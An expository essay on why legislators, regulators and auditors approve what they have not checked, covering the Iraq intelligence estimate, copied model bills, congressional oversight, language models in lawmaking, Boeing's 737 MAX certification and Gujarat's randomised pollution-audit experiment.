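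Three years later The Hill surveyed the senators who had voted and reported the results in *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*. Twenty-two said they had read the whole assessment, and the offices of 38 said they had not or could not recall. Both this figure and the Post's are uncertain. The Senate Intelligence Committee told The Hill that no record existed of who had read the assessment, and Jackson, in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, suspected that 22 was too high because senators would have been embarrassed to admit they had not read it.

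More reading might not have changed the outcome. Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, said that the dissents in the full assessment led him to vote against the war. Pat Roberts, another committee member, read the same text and believed that Iraq had the weapons. The assessment's main conclusion was wrong, and even the sceptics at the State Department saw signs of a limited nuclear effort. A careful reader could have learned that the agencies disagreed, but not that the weapons did not exist.

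Many senators defended themselves by pointing to their briefings. John Kerry said he had got the report "straight" from senior administration officials, who worked for the president requesting the authorisation. But Russ Feingold said the briefings had left him unconvinced, so a senator could also learn from officials with a stake in the vote by noticing how weak their case was.

### Bills that arrive already written

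A state legislator may sponsor a bill without having written it or knowing who did. Interest groups and associations circulate model bills, ready-made texts that a legislator in any state can introduce. In a two-year investigation, USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used a computer program to compare known model bills with nearly a million bills from the 50 states and Congress. They found at least 10,000 near-copies introduced over eight years, and more than 2,100 of them became law. The near-copies were about 1% of the bills compared, but the true share must be higher because the program could not detect ideas that had been copied in different words.

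A copied bill may still have been examined. A model bill may be better drafted than anything a part-time legislator could write alone, and some of the model bills in the investigation had uncontroversial aims, such as making it easier for members of the military to vote. "This is how all laws are written," said Allison Anderman, a lawyer at a gun-control group.

Reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, and 20 either did not know where their bill came from or claimed to have written at least part of it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, had put his name to 72 copied bills, 13 of which became law. Pennsylvania legislators recruit co-sponsors with short memos that leave out the bill's wording and its author. After seeing the list, Murt said he would reconsider his support for two of the bills.

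Lack of staff seems to be part of the reason. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray compared the wording of laws on 12 policies that spread across the states between 1982 and 2014. Less professional legislatures copied more text from states that had acted earlier, most likely because they lacked money for staff.

### Why members may be right not to read

Legislatures divide the work of examining bills. Committees specialise, staff summarise, and everyone else relies on **cues**, such as a trusted colleague's vote or an interest group's endorsement, instead of studying the question themselves. If all 435 House members had read the stimulus bill, they would have spent about 6,300 hours on it, mostly learning things that some colleague already knew. A member who reads two bills a year closely and follows good cues on the rest may well vote better than one who skims them all.

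Evidence suggests that cues can work. For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), the political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed Californians who had just voted on five competing ballot measures about car insurance. Voters who knew which measures the insurance industry favoured, but little else about them, voted much like voters who knew a lot. Legislators should be able to do even better, since they deal with the same colleagues for years and can stop trusting one who misleads them.

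A second chamber also helps catch bad clauses. If each chamber independently catches 60% of them, only 16% get past both. But the first chamber may check less carefully because it expects the second to check. If the first catches only 20% and the second still catches 60%, 32% get past both.

The AI section supports this defence. Specialists on the committee saw the section and objected, state officials took up the objection, and the Senate removed the section before it took effect. Requiring every House member to read 1,000 pages would have achieved the same result with much more work.

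However, the defence depends on the quality of the cues. In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argued that people can learn from a better-informed speaker if they have reason to think the speaker shares their interests. Otherwise, the speaker needs an outside incentive to be honest, such as a penalty for lying or a good chance that someone will check.

Relying on specialists works less well when text arrives late, because the specialists also need time to read it. Roll Call's *Sweeping budget package passes House after weeks of arm twisting* (2025) reports that House leaders released a 42-page amendment to the 2025 bill only hours before the final vote. Members who wanted a trusted colleague's opinion of those pages could get an informed one only if the colleague had read them that night.

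Legislators who rely on experts may also not know whose interests those experts represent. In 2017 Jerry Sonnenberg, a Colorado state senator, introduced a model bill called the Asbestos Transparency Act, which would have required people with asbestos-related cancer to seek money from a compensation trust before suing a company. Sonnenberg relied on experts to explain the bill, including Mark Behrens, a lawyer who has testified for such bills in at least 13 states. Behrens was a paid consultant to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, and the Center for Public Integrity reports that Sonnenberg did not know about the Chamber connection. Lupia's voters, by contrast, could use the insurance industry's position because they knew whose it was. Colorado's legislature still rejected the bill, in 2017 and again in 2018.

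Legislators who follow the same cue also make the same mistakes. If 200 members rely on the same summary from their leaders, they are in effect one reader, and all of them will miss anything it leaves out.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislatures also supervise the agencies that carry out their laws. Scholars used to complain that Congress neglected this work, but McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that these critics were looking for the wrong kind of oversight.

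In **police-patrol oversight**, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, using hearings, studies and field visits to look for violations. In **fire-alarm oversight**, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and organised groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. These rules can provide for public comment periods, rights to sue and access to documents. Members of Congress act when somebody complains.

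McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress have good reasons to prefer fire alarms to patrols. Much of a patrol's time goes to decisions that nobody objects to, and it still misses violations outside its sample. With alarms, other people do most of the looking, and a member who fixes a constituent's problem gets the credit. Congress might therefore hold few hearings because it relies on others to find violations, rather than because it has given up oversight.

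Suppose an agency makes 1,000 faulty decisions. A patrol that samples 5% of its decisions and recognises 60% of the faults will find about 30. If one victim in ten complains and Congress properly investigates half of the complaints, alarms will reveal 50. But if the victims cannot tell that anything went wrong, alarms will reveal none, while the patrol will still find about 30.

The state officials who objected to the AI section were a fire alarm of this sort, though for a bill rather than an agency. They could see at once what they would lose, and they had the standing to get senators' attention. The people harmed by thalidomide had neither advantage, because the damage became visible only when babies were born. An alarm may also come too late for the people harmed, as when the House investigated the Boeing 737 MAX only after two crashes. Organised industries can complain about a strict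 regulator far more easily than scattered consumers can complain about a lax one, so an agency that responds only to alarms may come to favour the industry it regulates.

### Hearings and the staff behind them

Legislators may hold a hearing as part of routine monitoring or in response to a complaint, and either kind may change nothing. In *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018), the legal scholar Brian Feinstein found that problems at federal agencies were less likely to recur if they had been the subject of congressional hearings. This is some of the most direct evidence that legislative oversight affects agencies. It is not conclusive, because committees choose which problems to examine and may prefer those an agency can fix.

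Members often make speeches at hearings instead of asking questions. Ju Yeon Park measured this in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), using 12,820 transcripts of House committee hearings from 1997 to 2016. She trained a program on people's ratings to score how far each statement was a political message. Members grandstanded more when they had less power over policy. For example, minority members grandstanded more when the other party also held the presidency, and ordinary members of powerful committees did so more than their chairs. Grandstanding was also more common in committees on foreign affairs and national security, where the president has most of the power. This suggests that some grandstanding results from a weak fourth link in the chain, because members who cannot act on what they learn have less reason to ask questions.

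Hearings staged for publicity can still put pressure on an administration. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler, in *Investigating the President* (2016), found that congressional investigations lower a president's approval rating. In terms of the inspection game, publicity raises the penalty for being caught. It does little to help find faults that nobody yet knows about, because that requires people with time to read documents and talk to witnesses before the hearing.

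Congress has fewer staff to examine bills and agencies than it once did. In 1995 a new Republican majority in the House cut committee staff by about a third, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on scientific questions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, shrank from around 5,000 employees at the end of the 1970s to around 3,000 by the mid-2010s. According to Curry, party leaders also control a growing share of the remaining staff resources. Databases and search tools let each person review more material, so a smaller staff does not prove that oversight is worse. But when experts work for party leaders, ordinary members cannot rely on them for an independent check on what those leaders say.

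### Rules that Parliament almost never rejects

In Britain, ministers make much of the law. Acts of Parliament let them fill in the details through **statutory instruments**, which can do anything from setting a fee to creating a criminal offence. By the Hansard Society's count, Parliament rejected 17 of roughly 170,000 instruments in the 65 years after 1950, or about one in 10,000. By the end of that period, the House of Commons had not rejected one since 1979.

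The rejection rate alone does not show how closely Parliament examines instruments. It could be low because ministers expect a check and draft carefully, or because nobody looks at the instruments at all. The rate also leaves out cases where scrutiny leads to a correction rather than a rejection. A joint committee of both Houses examines instruments for legal and drafting defects, and a department that receives a critical report often withdraws the instrument or issues a corrected one.

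The procedure is better evidence. Most instruments become law automatically unless one of the Houses objects within a fixed period, usually 40 days, and the government largely controls whether the Commons gets time to debate an objection. Parliament can almost never amend an instrument, so a member who finds one bad paragraph in a set of otherwise necessary regulations has to accept or reject the whole set. A Commons committee that debates an instrument cannot block it, and decides only that it has considered the instrument. Much of the weakness therefore comes from Parliament's limited power to act, which more careful reading would not fix. The share of defective instruments that the committees catch would be a far better measure than the rejection rate, but nobody knows how many instruments are defective.

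### Language models in legislative work

Language models have begun to change how legislation is written and read. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters before learning that ChatGPT had written it. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced plans to use AI to draft new laws and propose amendments to existing ones. That September, the US House announced that it would start giving its staff access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which it had banned them from using the year before. In the executive branch, ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations.

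AI models could greatly help legislators examine bills. A member's office could have a model search a 1,000-page bill for every section that limits what states may do, and get an answer long before the vote. Members would then have a source of information that their leaders do not control, and late amendments would be less of an obstacle.

A general summary would help much less. If the 2025 bill had about as many words per page as the stimulus, the AI section made up roughly 0.3% of it, and a 500-word summary with space allotted by length would have given that section one or two words. A model might rank the section as important and give it more space, but the member would then be relying on the model instead of the party to decide what is important. Greene would have done better to ask about state powers, which she already knew she cared about, but that approach works only for concerns a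 member can name in advance.

Drafting tools may also give legislators more to read. If a lobbyist can produce a plausible bill for each of the 50 states in an afternoon, or a party's staff can write a 42-page amendment in an hour, the same number of members will have more text to examine. Whether reading tools can keep up depends on how often they miss a clause that the member would have opposed. A legislature could measure this by testing the tools on old bills whose contentious clauses are already known.

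## How do regulators come to approve what they have not checked?

Regulators usually have more specialists than legislatures do, and they can spend years on one aircraft or one bank. But they get most of their information from the firm they regulate, which often has far more engineers or accountants than they do. A regulator may approve something dangerous because the industry has captured the regulator, which is the explanation critics tend to give. It may also do so because it has too few staff, because the firm deceived it, or because a law required it to leave the checking to the firm.

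### What capture is and how to prove it

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, whereas many economists then assumed that governments regulated to protect the public from monopolies and other market failures. Stigler based his argument on the time and money it takes to participate in politics. If a rule costs each of 200 million consumers a dollar a year and earns ten firms $20 million each, hardly any consumer will bother to fight it, but each firm can afford a lobbyist. Firms with such influence often want protection from competitors. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which American airlines could fly where, had not admitted a new major airline since it was created in 1938.

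In Stigler's account, a captured regulator is too strict, at least towards newcomers. Today people mostly use **regulatory capture** for the opposite complaint, that a regulator is too lenient with the firms it oversees.

Industries can influence regulators in several ways. In material capture, the industry offers officials or the politicians who oversee them something valuable, such as a future job or campaign money. In informational capture, the regulator depends on the industry to understand the problem. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a version of this in which firms submit so much technical material that the agency cannot pick out what matters. In cultural capture, which the legal scholar James Kwak described in banking, regulators come to share the industry's views, without being offered anything, because they admire its people or move in the same circles.

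Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought that scholars were using the word too loosely. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) they asked anyone alleging capture to do three things:

- say what the public interest requires, clearly enough for others to dispute it
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry meant to bring about the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

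They also separated strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation does more good than harm but less good than it should.

Many allegations of capture fail this test because they show only that a decision helped a firm, which is true of every approval, including the correct ones. A pattern of favourable decisions is not enough either. Carpenter showed with a mathematical model in 2004 that a drug regulator could appear to favour older and larger firms even if nobody had captured it. An official's past work in the industry doesn't prove capture, because the official might go easy on former colleagues or might know especially well where they hide their mistakes.

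Intent is probably the hardest part of regulatory capture to prove, because the evidence is in private emails and conversations. Investigators usually see this evidence only after a disaster, so the documented cases are a poor guide to how common capture is.

### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

Investigators got that kind of access after two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report and blamed the crashes partly on regulatory capture at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Some of their wording may be too strong, but much of their evidence comes from Boeing's own emails.

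A new aircraft design needs a type certificate from the FAA, and each plane built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate. **Delegated certification** lets a regulated firm's employees make findings of compliance on the regulator's behalf. The FAA has used it for more than 50 years.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at a company to act on its behalf, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that authorises the company itself, and a company as experienced as Boeing chooses the engineers with little FAA involvement. Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorised representatives. They were still supposed to act for the FAA, but like auditors they were paid by the firm whose work they judged. Their communication with the FAA's specialists also went through Boeing managers, partly to reduce the number of inquiries the FAA received.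 In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The FAA intended to delegate low-risk, well-understood designs and keep the new or safety-critical ones for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91.

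### What the FAA did and did not know about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. This software could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when the plane was flying normally.

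Federal rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. A one-sensor design could meet them only if pilots would correct a false activation in time, and federal guidance assumes that they respond within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic." At least four authorised representatives knew about this, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, which no rule specifically required them to do.

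In June 2013, Boeing staff discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact." They planned to tell outsiders that it was an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, and an authorised representative agreed. Boeing later wrote to the committee that the staff had simply decided to keep the name MCAS, but did not mention the plan for what to tell outsiders.

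Boeing stood to lose a lot of money if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 firm orders, a discount of at least $1 million per plane in that case.

Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. The FAA at first kept responsibility for reviewing the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated that too.

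On 30 March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail's stabiliser further at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Three FAA offices had a part in overseeing MCAS:

| FAA office | Its job | Did it know about the redesign before the first crash? |
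|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Pilot training requirements | No, although it agreed to take MCAS out of the manual |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Overseeing the work delegated to Boeing | No, because Boeing did not notify it or update the certification plans |
| Aircraft Certification Office | Test flights | Yes, because the redesign affected tests it took part in, but it did not tell the other offices |

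The FAA therefore had some of the information it needed, but the officials deciding about the manual did not. The check failed at the first link in the chain described in the first section, though a colleague could have fixed this by emailing them the information.

Boeing's own engineers came closer to finding the fault. In 2015, one authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments, decided there was "No real requirement violation," and did not pass the concerns on to the FAA.

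The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times. On the plane's previous flight, an extra pilot in the cockpit had recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. This suggests Boeing's assumption about pilots had some basis, but the plane's safety should not have depended on it. On 10 March 2019 MCAS forced down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in similar circumstances, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

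### Compliant and unsafe

After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The House committee's staff argued that if a compliant plane could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed."

The transportation secretary and several members of Congress had also asked for a review, which the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General published in February 2021 as *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that gaps in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to Centre for Aviation's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021). AVweb reported that one gap was the guidance's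 inadequate treatment of new technology in existing aircraft models. The MAX was the 12th model derived from the original 737, which was certified in 1967.

The compliance finding depended on the assumption that pilots would respond in time. Anyone who accepted this could check the rest of the reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. To discover that the plane was unsafe, somebody had to test the assumption, and Boeing had evidence against it from 2012.

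The planes did fail to meet one requirement. The approved design included an alert to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but on more than 80% of the MAX fleet the alert did not work. Boeing knew this for over a year before the first crash. The FAA later said that its safety regulations had not required the alert, but that Boeing had to install it once it was part of the approved design. The missing alert was therefore a breach, while a flight-control system that depended on one sensor passed certification.

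### When managers overruled specialists

Staff in two of the three FAA offices could not object to the redesigned MCAS because they did not know about it. In other cases, FAA specialists objected but were overruled. For example, they worried that fragments from an exploding engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable. In 1989, engine fragments had disabled the controls of a DC-10, which crashed in Iowa, killing 112 people. The FAA had warned Boeing in 1997 that it would review its position on the 737's controls if Boeing introduced new engines, as Boeing did on the MAX.

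At least six specialists rejected the method FAA managers proposed for Boeing to show that the rudder cable complied with regulations. An expert panel concluded in January 2017 that the method did not meet the minimum level of safety, and an oversight board backed the panel. The responsible manager replied that everyone had followed all the rules, orders and procedures, and closed the matter. The House committee counted 18 FAA officials whom the manager overrode: 13 technical experts, four managers and a pilot. Managers are entitled to overrule their staff, and the rudder cable played no part in the two crashes. But the manager's reply defended the procedure without addressing the specialists' concern about the cable.

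A similar dispute arose over the lithium batteries in Boeing's 787. A former FAA engineer testified to the committee that a colleague had proposed enclosing them in a steel container. Managers left the decision to Boeing's delegated unit, which concluded that the batteries did not need one. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container.

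These cases don't show how often managers are wrong to overrule specialists. The committee heard from people who were unhappy with a decision, so cases where the overruled objection turned out to be mistaken were unlikely to be reported to Congress.

### Was it capture?

The 737 MAX case meets the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test, since nobody disputes that the public wants planes that can survive a faulty sensor.

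The shift away from that interest is harder to establish. Boeing ended up with 87% of the MAX's certification tasks, but that share was not unusual. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. If the FAA had moved towards industry, it had done so for all of these manufacturers. The rudder cable is better evidence, because the FAA had stated in advance what it expected and then accepted less.

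The 2013 minutes show Boeing staff trying to avoid scrutiny. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. But deception is awkward evidence for capture, because Boeing would have had less reason to deceive the FAA if the agency had been willing to do whatever Boeing wanted.

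Boeing also helped shape the system of delegation. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry on problems in its certification process. The FAA set up a committee co-chaired by Ali Bahrami, who ran the FAA's office for large aircraft, and a Boeing adviser on delegation. The FAA then expanded delegation based on the committee's recommendations. Bahrami left in 2013 for the aerospace industry's trade association and returned in 2017 as the FAA's head of aviation safety. His moves between the FAA and industry look like material or cultural capture, but he was away from the FAA for most of the MAX's certification, so his decisions cannot explain much of what happened then.

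An FAA survey also suggests that industry had too much influence. Of the certification staff who answered, 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. But only 25% of the 7,147 people invited answered, and those who were unhappy may have been more likely to respond.

Understaffing would explain much of the MCAS failure even without regulatory capture. An international panel that reviewed the certification counted 24 engineers in the FAA office overseeing Boeing, six of them senior, for about 1,500 authorised representatives. If each engineer worked 1,800 hours a year and did nothing else, each representative would get about 29 hours of attention a year. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources two years after the second crash.

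Regulators who delegate work can also lose the expertise they need to supervise it. The international panel suggested that FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge compliance because they had not been involved in the work. Engineers who no longer follow a design closely can still check paperwork. The inspector general had found in 2015 that the FAA's oversight of delegated work often turned up minor problems, such as paperwork errors, instead of threats to critical systems.

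Another explanation is that Congress wanted the FAA to delegate. A law passed in October 2018 shows this, although it came a few weeks before the Lion Air crash, too late to affect the MAX. The law required the agency to delegate fully the functions it had authorised a company to perform, unless an investigation showed that a limit was needed for safety.

These explanations can all be true together. Industry lobbied for more delegation, so a statute that constrains the regulator may itself be a product of capture, and Stigler's theory was largely about how industries obtain laws. The direction of a regulator's errors can help separate understaffing from capture. A short-staffed regulator should be slow with good applications as well as careless with bad ones, while a captured one should err mainly in the firm's favour. Delegation makes this test less useful, because a short-staffed regulator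 can hand over the work and approve on time.

On this evidence, weak capture seems to describe how the FAA's managers handled the rudder cable, and perhaps how delegation grew. The approval of MCAS had more to do with concealment, thin staffing and a lack of communication between FAA offices. Calling all of it capture would suggest replacing the FAA's leaders, but that would not have ensured that the training group learned about the redesign.

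### The regulator that saw the problem

Unlike the FAA, the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had the relevant information. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review.

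Examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for that risk, but the bank failed before they did. They also began preparing an enforcement agreement in the summer of 2022 and were still working on it in March 2023, when depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day.

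Capture does not explain this very well either. The bank's chief executive did urge the Senate in 2015 to ease the rules for banks of its size, and Congress did so in 2018, but other banks wanted the same law. He also sat on the board of the regional Federal Reserve Bank whose staff supervised his own bank, although the Federal Reserve says such directors have no role in supervision. The review did not show that anyone had persuaded the examiners to hold back.

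The review put more weight on a change in policy. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Michael Barr, who wrote the review, was the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. The policy had changed under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who rejected the review's account. So the review, like the House committee's report, came from people who stood to gain from its conclusion. The dates of the warnings are the same whichever account is right.

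The FAA was in a similar position between the two MAX crashes. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had already ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a false activation, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came three months after the estimate. By then the FAA had the information and the authority to ground the fleet but had not done so.

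### Why regulators delegate anyway

Even after the MAX, it's hard to see who other than manufacturers would do all the work of certifying aircraft. The people who design a new aircraft understand it best. Even if Boeing's 1,500 representatives spent only a quarter of their time on FAA work, replacing them would take 375 full-time engineers, more than 15 times as many as the FAA had in the office overseeing Boeing. Those engineers would also lose touch with current designs after some years away from industry. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for similar reasons.

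Flying has also become very safe under delegation. According to the FAA, deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in the 20 years before the MAX crashes, and American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. In May 2019, two months after the second crash, the FAA's acting head cited a similar figure, "One fatality in 10 years." That figure covers only American airlines, so it excludes the 346 people who died in the MAX crashes on Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines.

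The safety record is still impressive, but many things contribute to it, including better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control. It shows that flying can be very safe when checks are delegated, but not how many faults those checks find, because a well-designed plane would fly safely even if nobody checked it.

The FAA's original principle of delegating familiar work and keeping whatever is new or dangerous seems sound, but someone has to decide which parts are new or dangerous. On the MAX, Boeing strongly influenced that decision through its description of MCAS, and it had much to gain from the outcome.

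### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, a rule that would have covered the ten-second test. It also requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with those employees. The FAA can no longer delegate work on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. These rules are fairly specific to what went wrong with MCAS, so they may be less useful against other kinds of failure.

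*Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the inspector general's conclusion that "much work remains" on the FAA's guidance and processes.

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX planes in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In January 2024 a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, because someone at the factory had not put back the bolts that held it. Boeing had delivered the plane about two months earlier, when the FAA was issuing every MAX certificate itself. The FAA's final check did not catch the fault, which was by then hidden behind the cabin wall. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 jets a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*.

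An expert panel required by the 2020 law reported seven weeks later. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and it found that procedures were so complicated and changed so often that they confused staff. Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit, leaving managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against the unit's members, but managers could still do so through decisions about pay and layoffs. The reorganisation was therefore more than symbolic compliance, but it had not made the unit independent.

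In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. From 29 September it again let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 planes, alternating weeks with the FAA (FAA, 2025). On 20 July 2026 it returned this authority for all MAX and 787 planes. *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (Claims Journal, 2026) noted that regaining regulators' trust was crucial to Boeing's plans to build more planes.

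The alternate weeks amounted to an experiment, because planes finished in odd and even weeks should be much alike. The FAA (2026) said that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. This is better evidence than regulators usually have about delegation, but the announcement gave no figures, and Boeing knew that the FAA was watching. Both sets of inspectors could also have missed the same faults, such as problems with bolts behind a cabin wall.

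The FAA's stronger argument is that returning the final check lets its inspectors spend more time on earlier stages of production, when they can still see defects such as missing bolts. That would justify giving up the final check if the inspectors do spend the time there.

Airworthiness certificates cover how Boeing builds each plane, but MCAS was a fault in the design. In August 2026, after almost a decade of review, the FAA approved the design of a smaller model, the MAX-7. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other novel or safety-critical areas, and had required changes to the flight-control software and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. The old anti-ice system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. Boeing had asked for a temporary exemption so it could sell the MAX-7 before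 fixing this, but withdrew the request in January 2024 after the door panel blew out and a senator objected. The FAA therefore never had to rule on the exemption, and its ruling would have been a good test of how far the agency had changed.

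## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Boeing's authorised representatives judged the work of their own employer. Even an outside auditor, who looks more independent, risks losing a client by reporting bad news, because the company under examination usually chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market that worked differently. They persuaded an Indian regulator to let them create one, which they ran for two years alongside the ordinary system.

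### How plants bought a passing grade

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to hire private auditors because government inspections were not enforcing the pollution limits. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which can close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

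The court added several safeguards. Each four-person audit team needed degrees in specified subjects and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements. The board did not trust the reports and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits because the board was not following up on them, but the court refused.

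To measure the reports' errors, the researchers used **back-checks**, in which a second, independent team measures a sample of what the first checker reported on. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit and 73% just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The back-checks put 59% above the limit and 19% in that range.

The back-checks did not find the auditors' cluster of readings below the limit, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Some auditors seem to have written down a plausible passing reading without measuring, even where an honest reading would have made the plant look better.

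### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
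- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants in the old system without warning the plants' auditors. The estimates across all the pollutants they compared are roughly as follows.

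| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Excess of reported over measured compliance | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Under the old system, about 44% of readings were over the limit and auditors reported 15.5% as over, so they caught at most 35% of the violations, even if every violation they reported was real. Under the new system, they caught at most 86%. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor would sometimes disagree with a back-check too, but honest disagreements should not nearly all favour the plant.

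In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so better auditors do not explain the change. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, and did so more honestly when they had better reasons to.

### Did the plants pollute less?

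About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions again. Plants in the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

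The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many of them remained over the limit. Honest audits gave the board better information, and these plants had the most reason to expect the board to act on it. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit.

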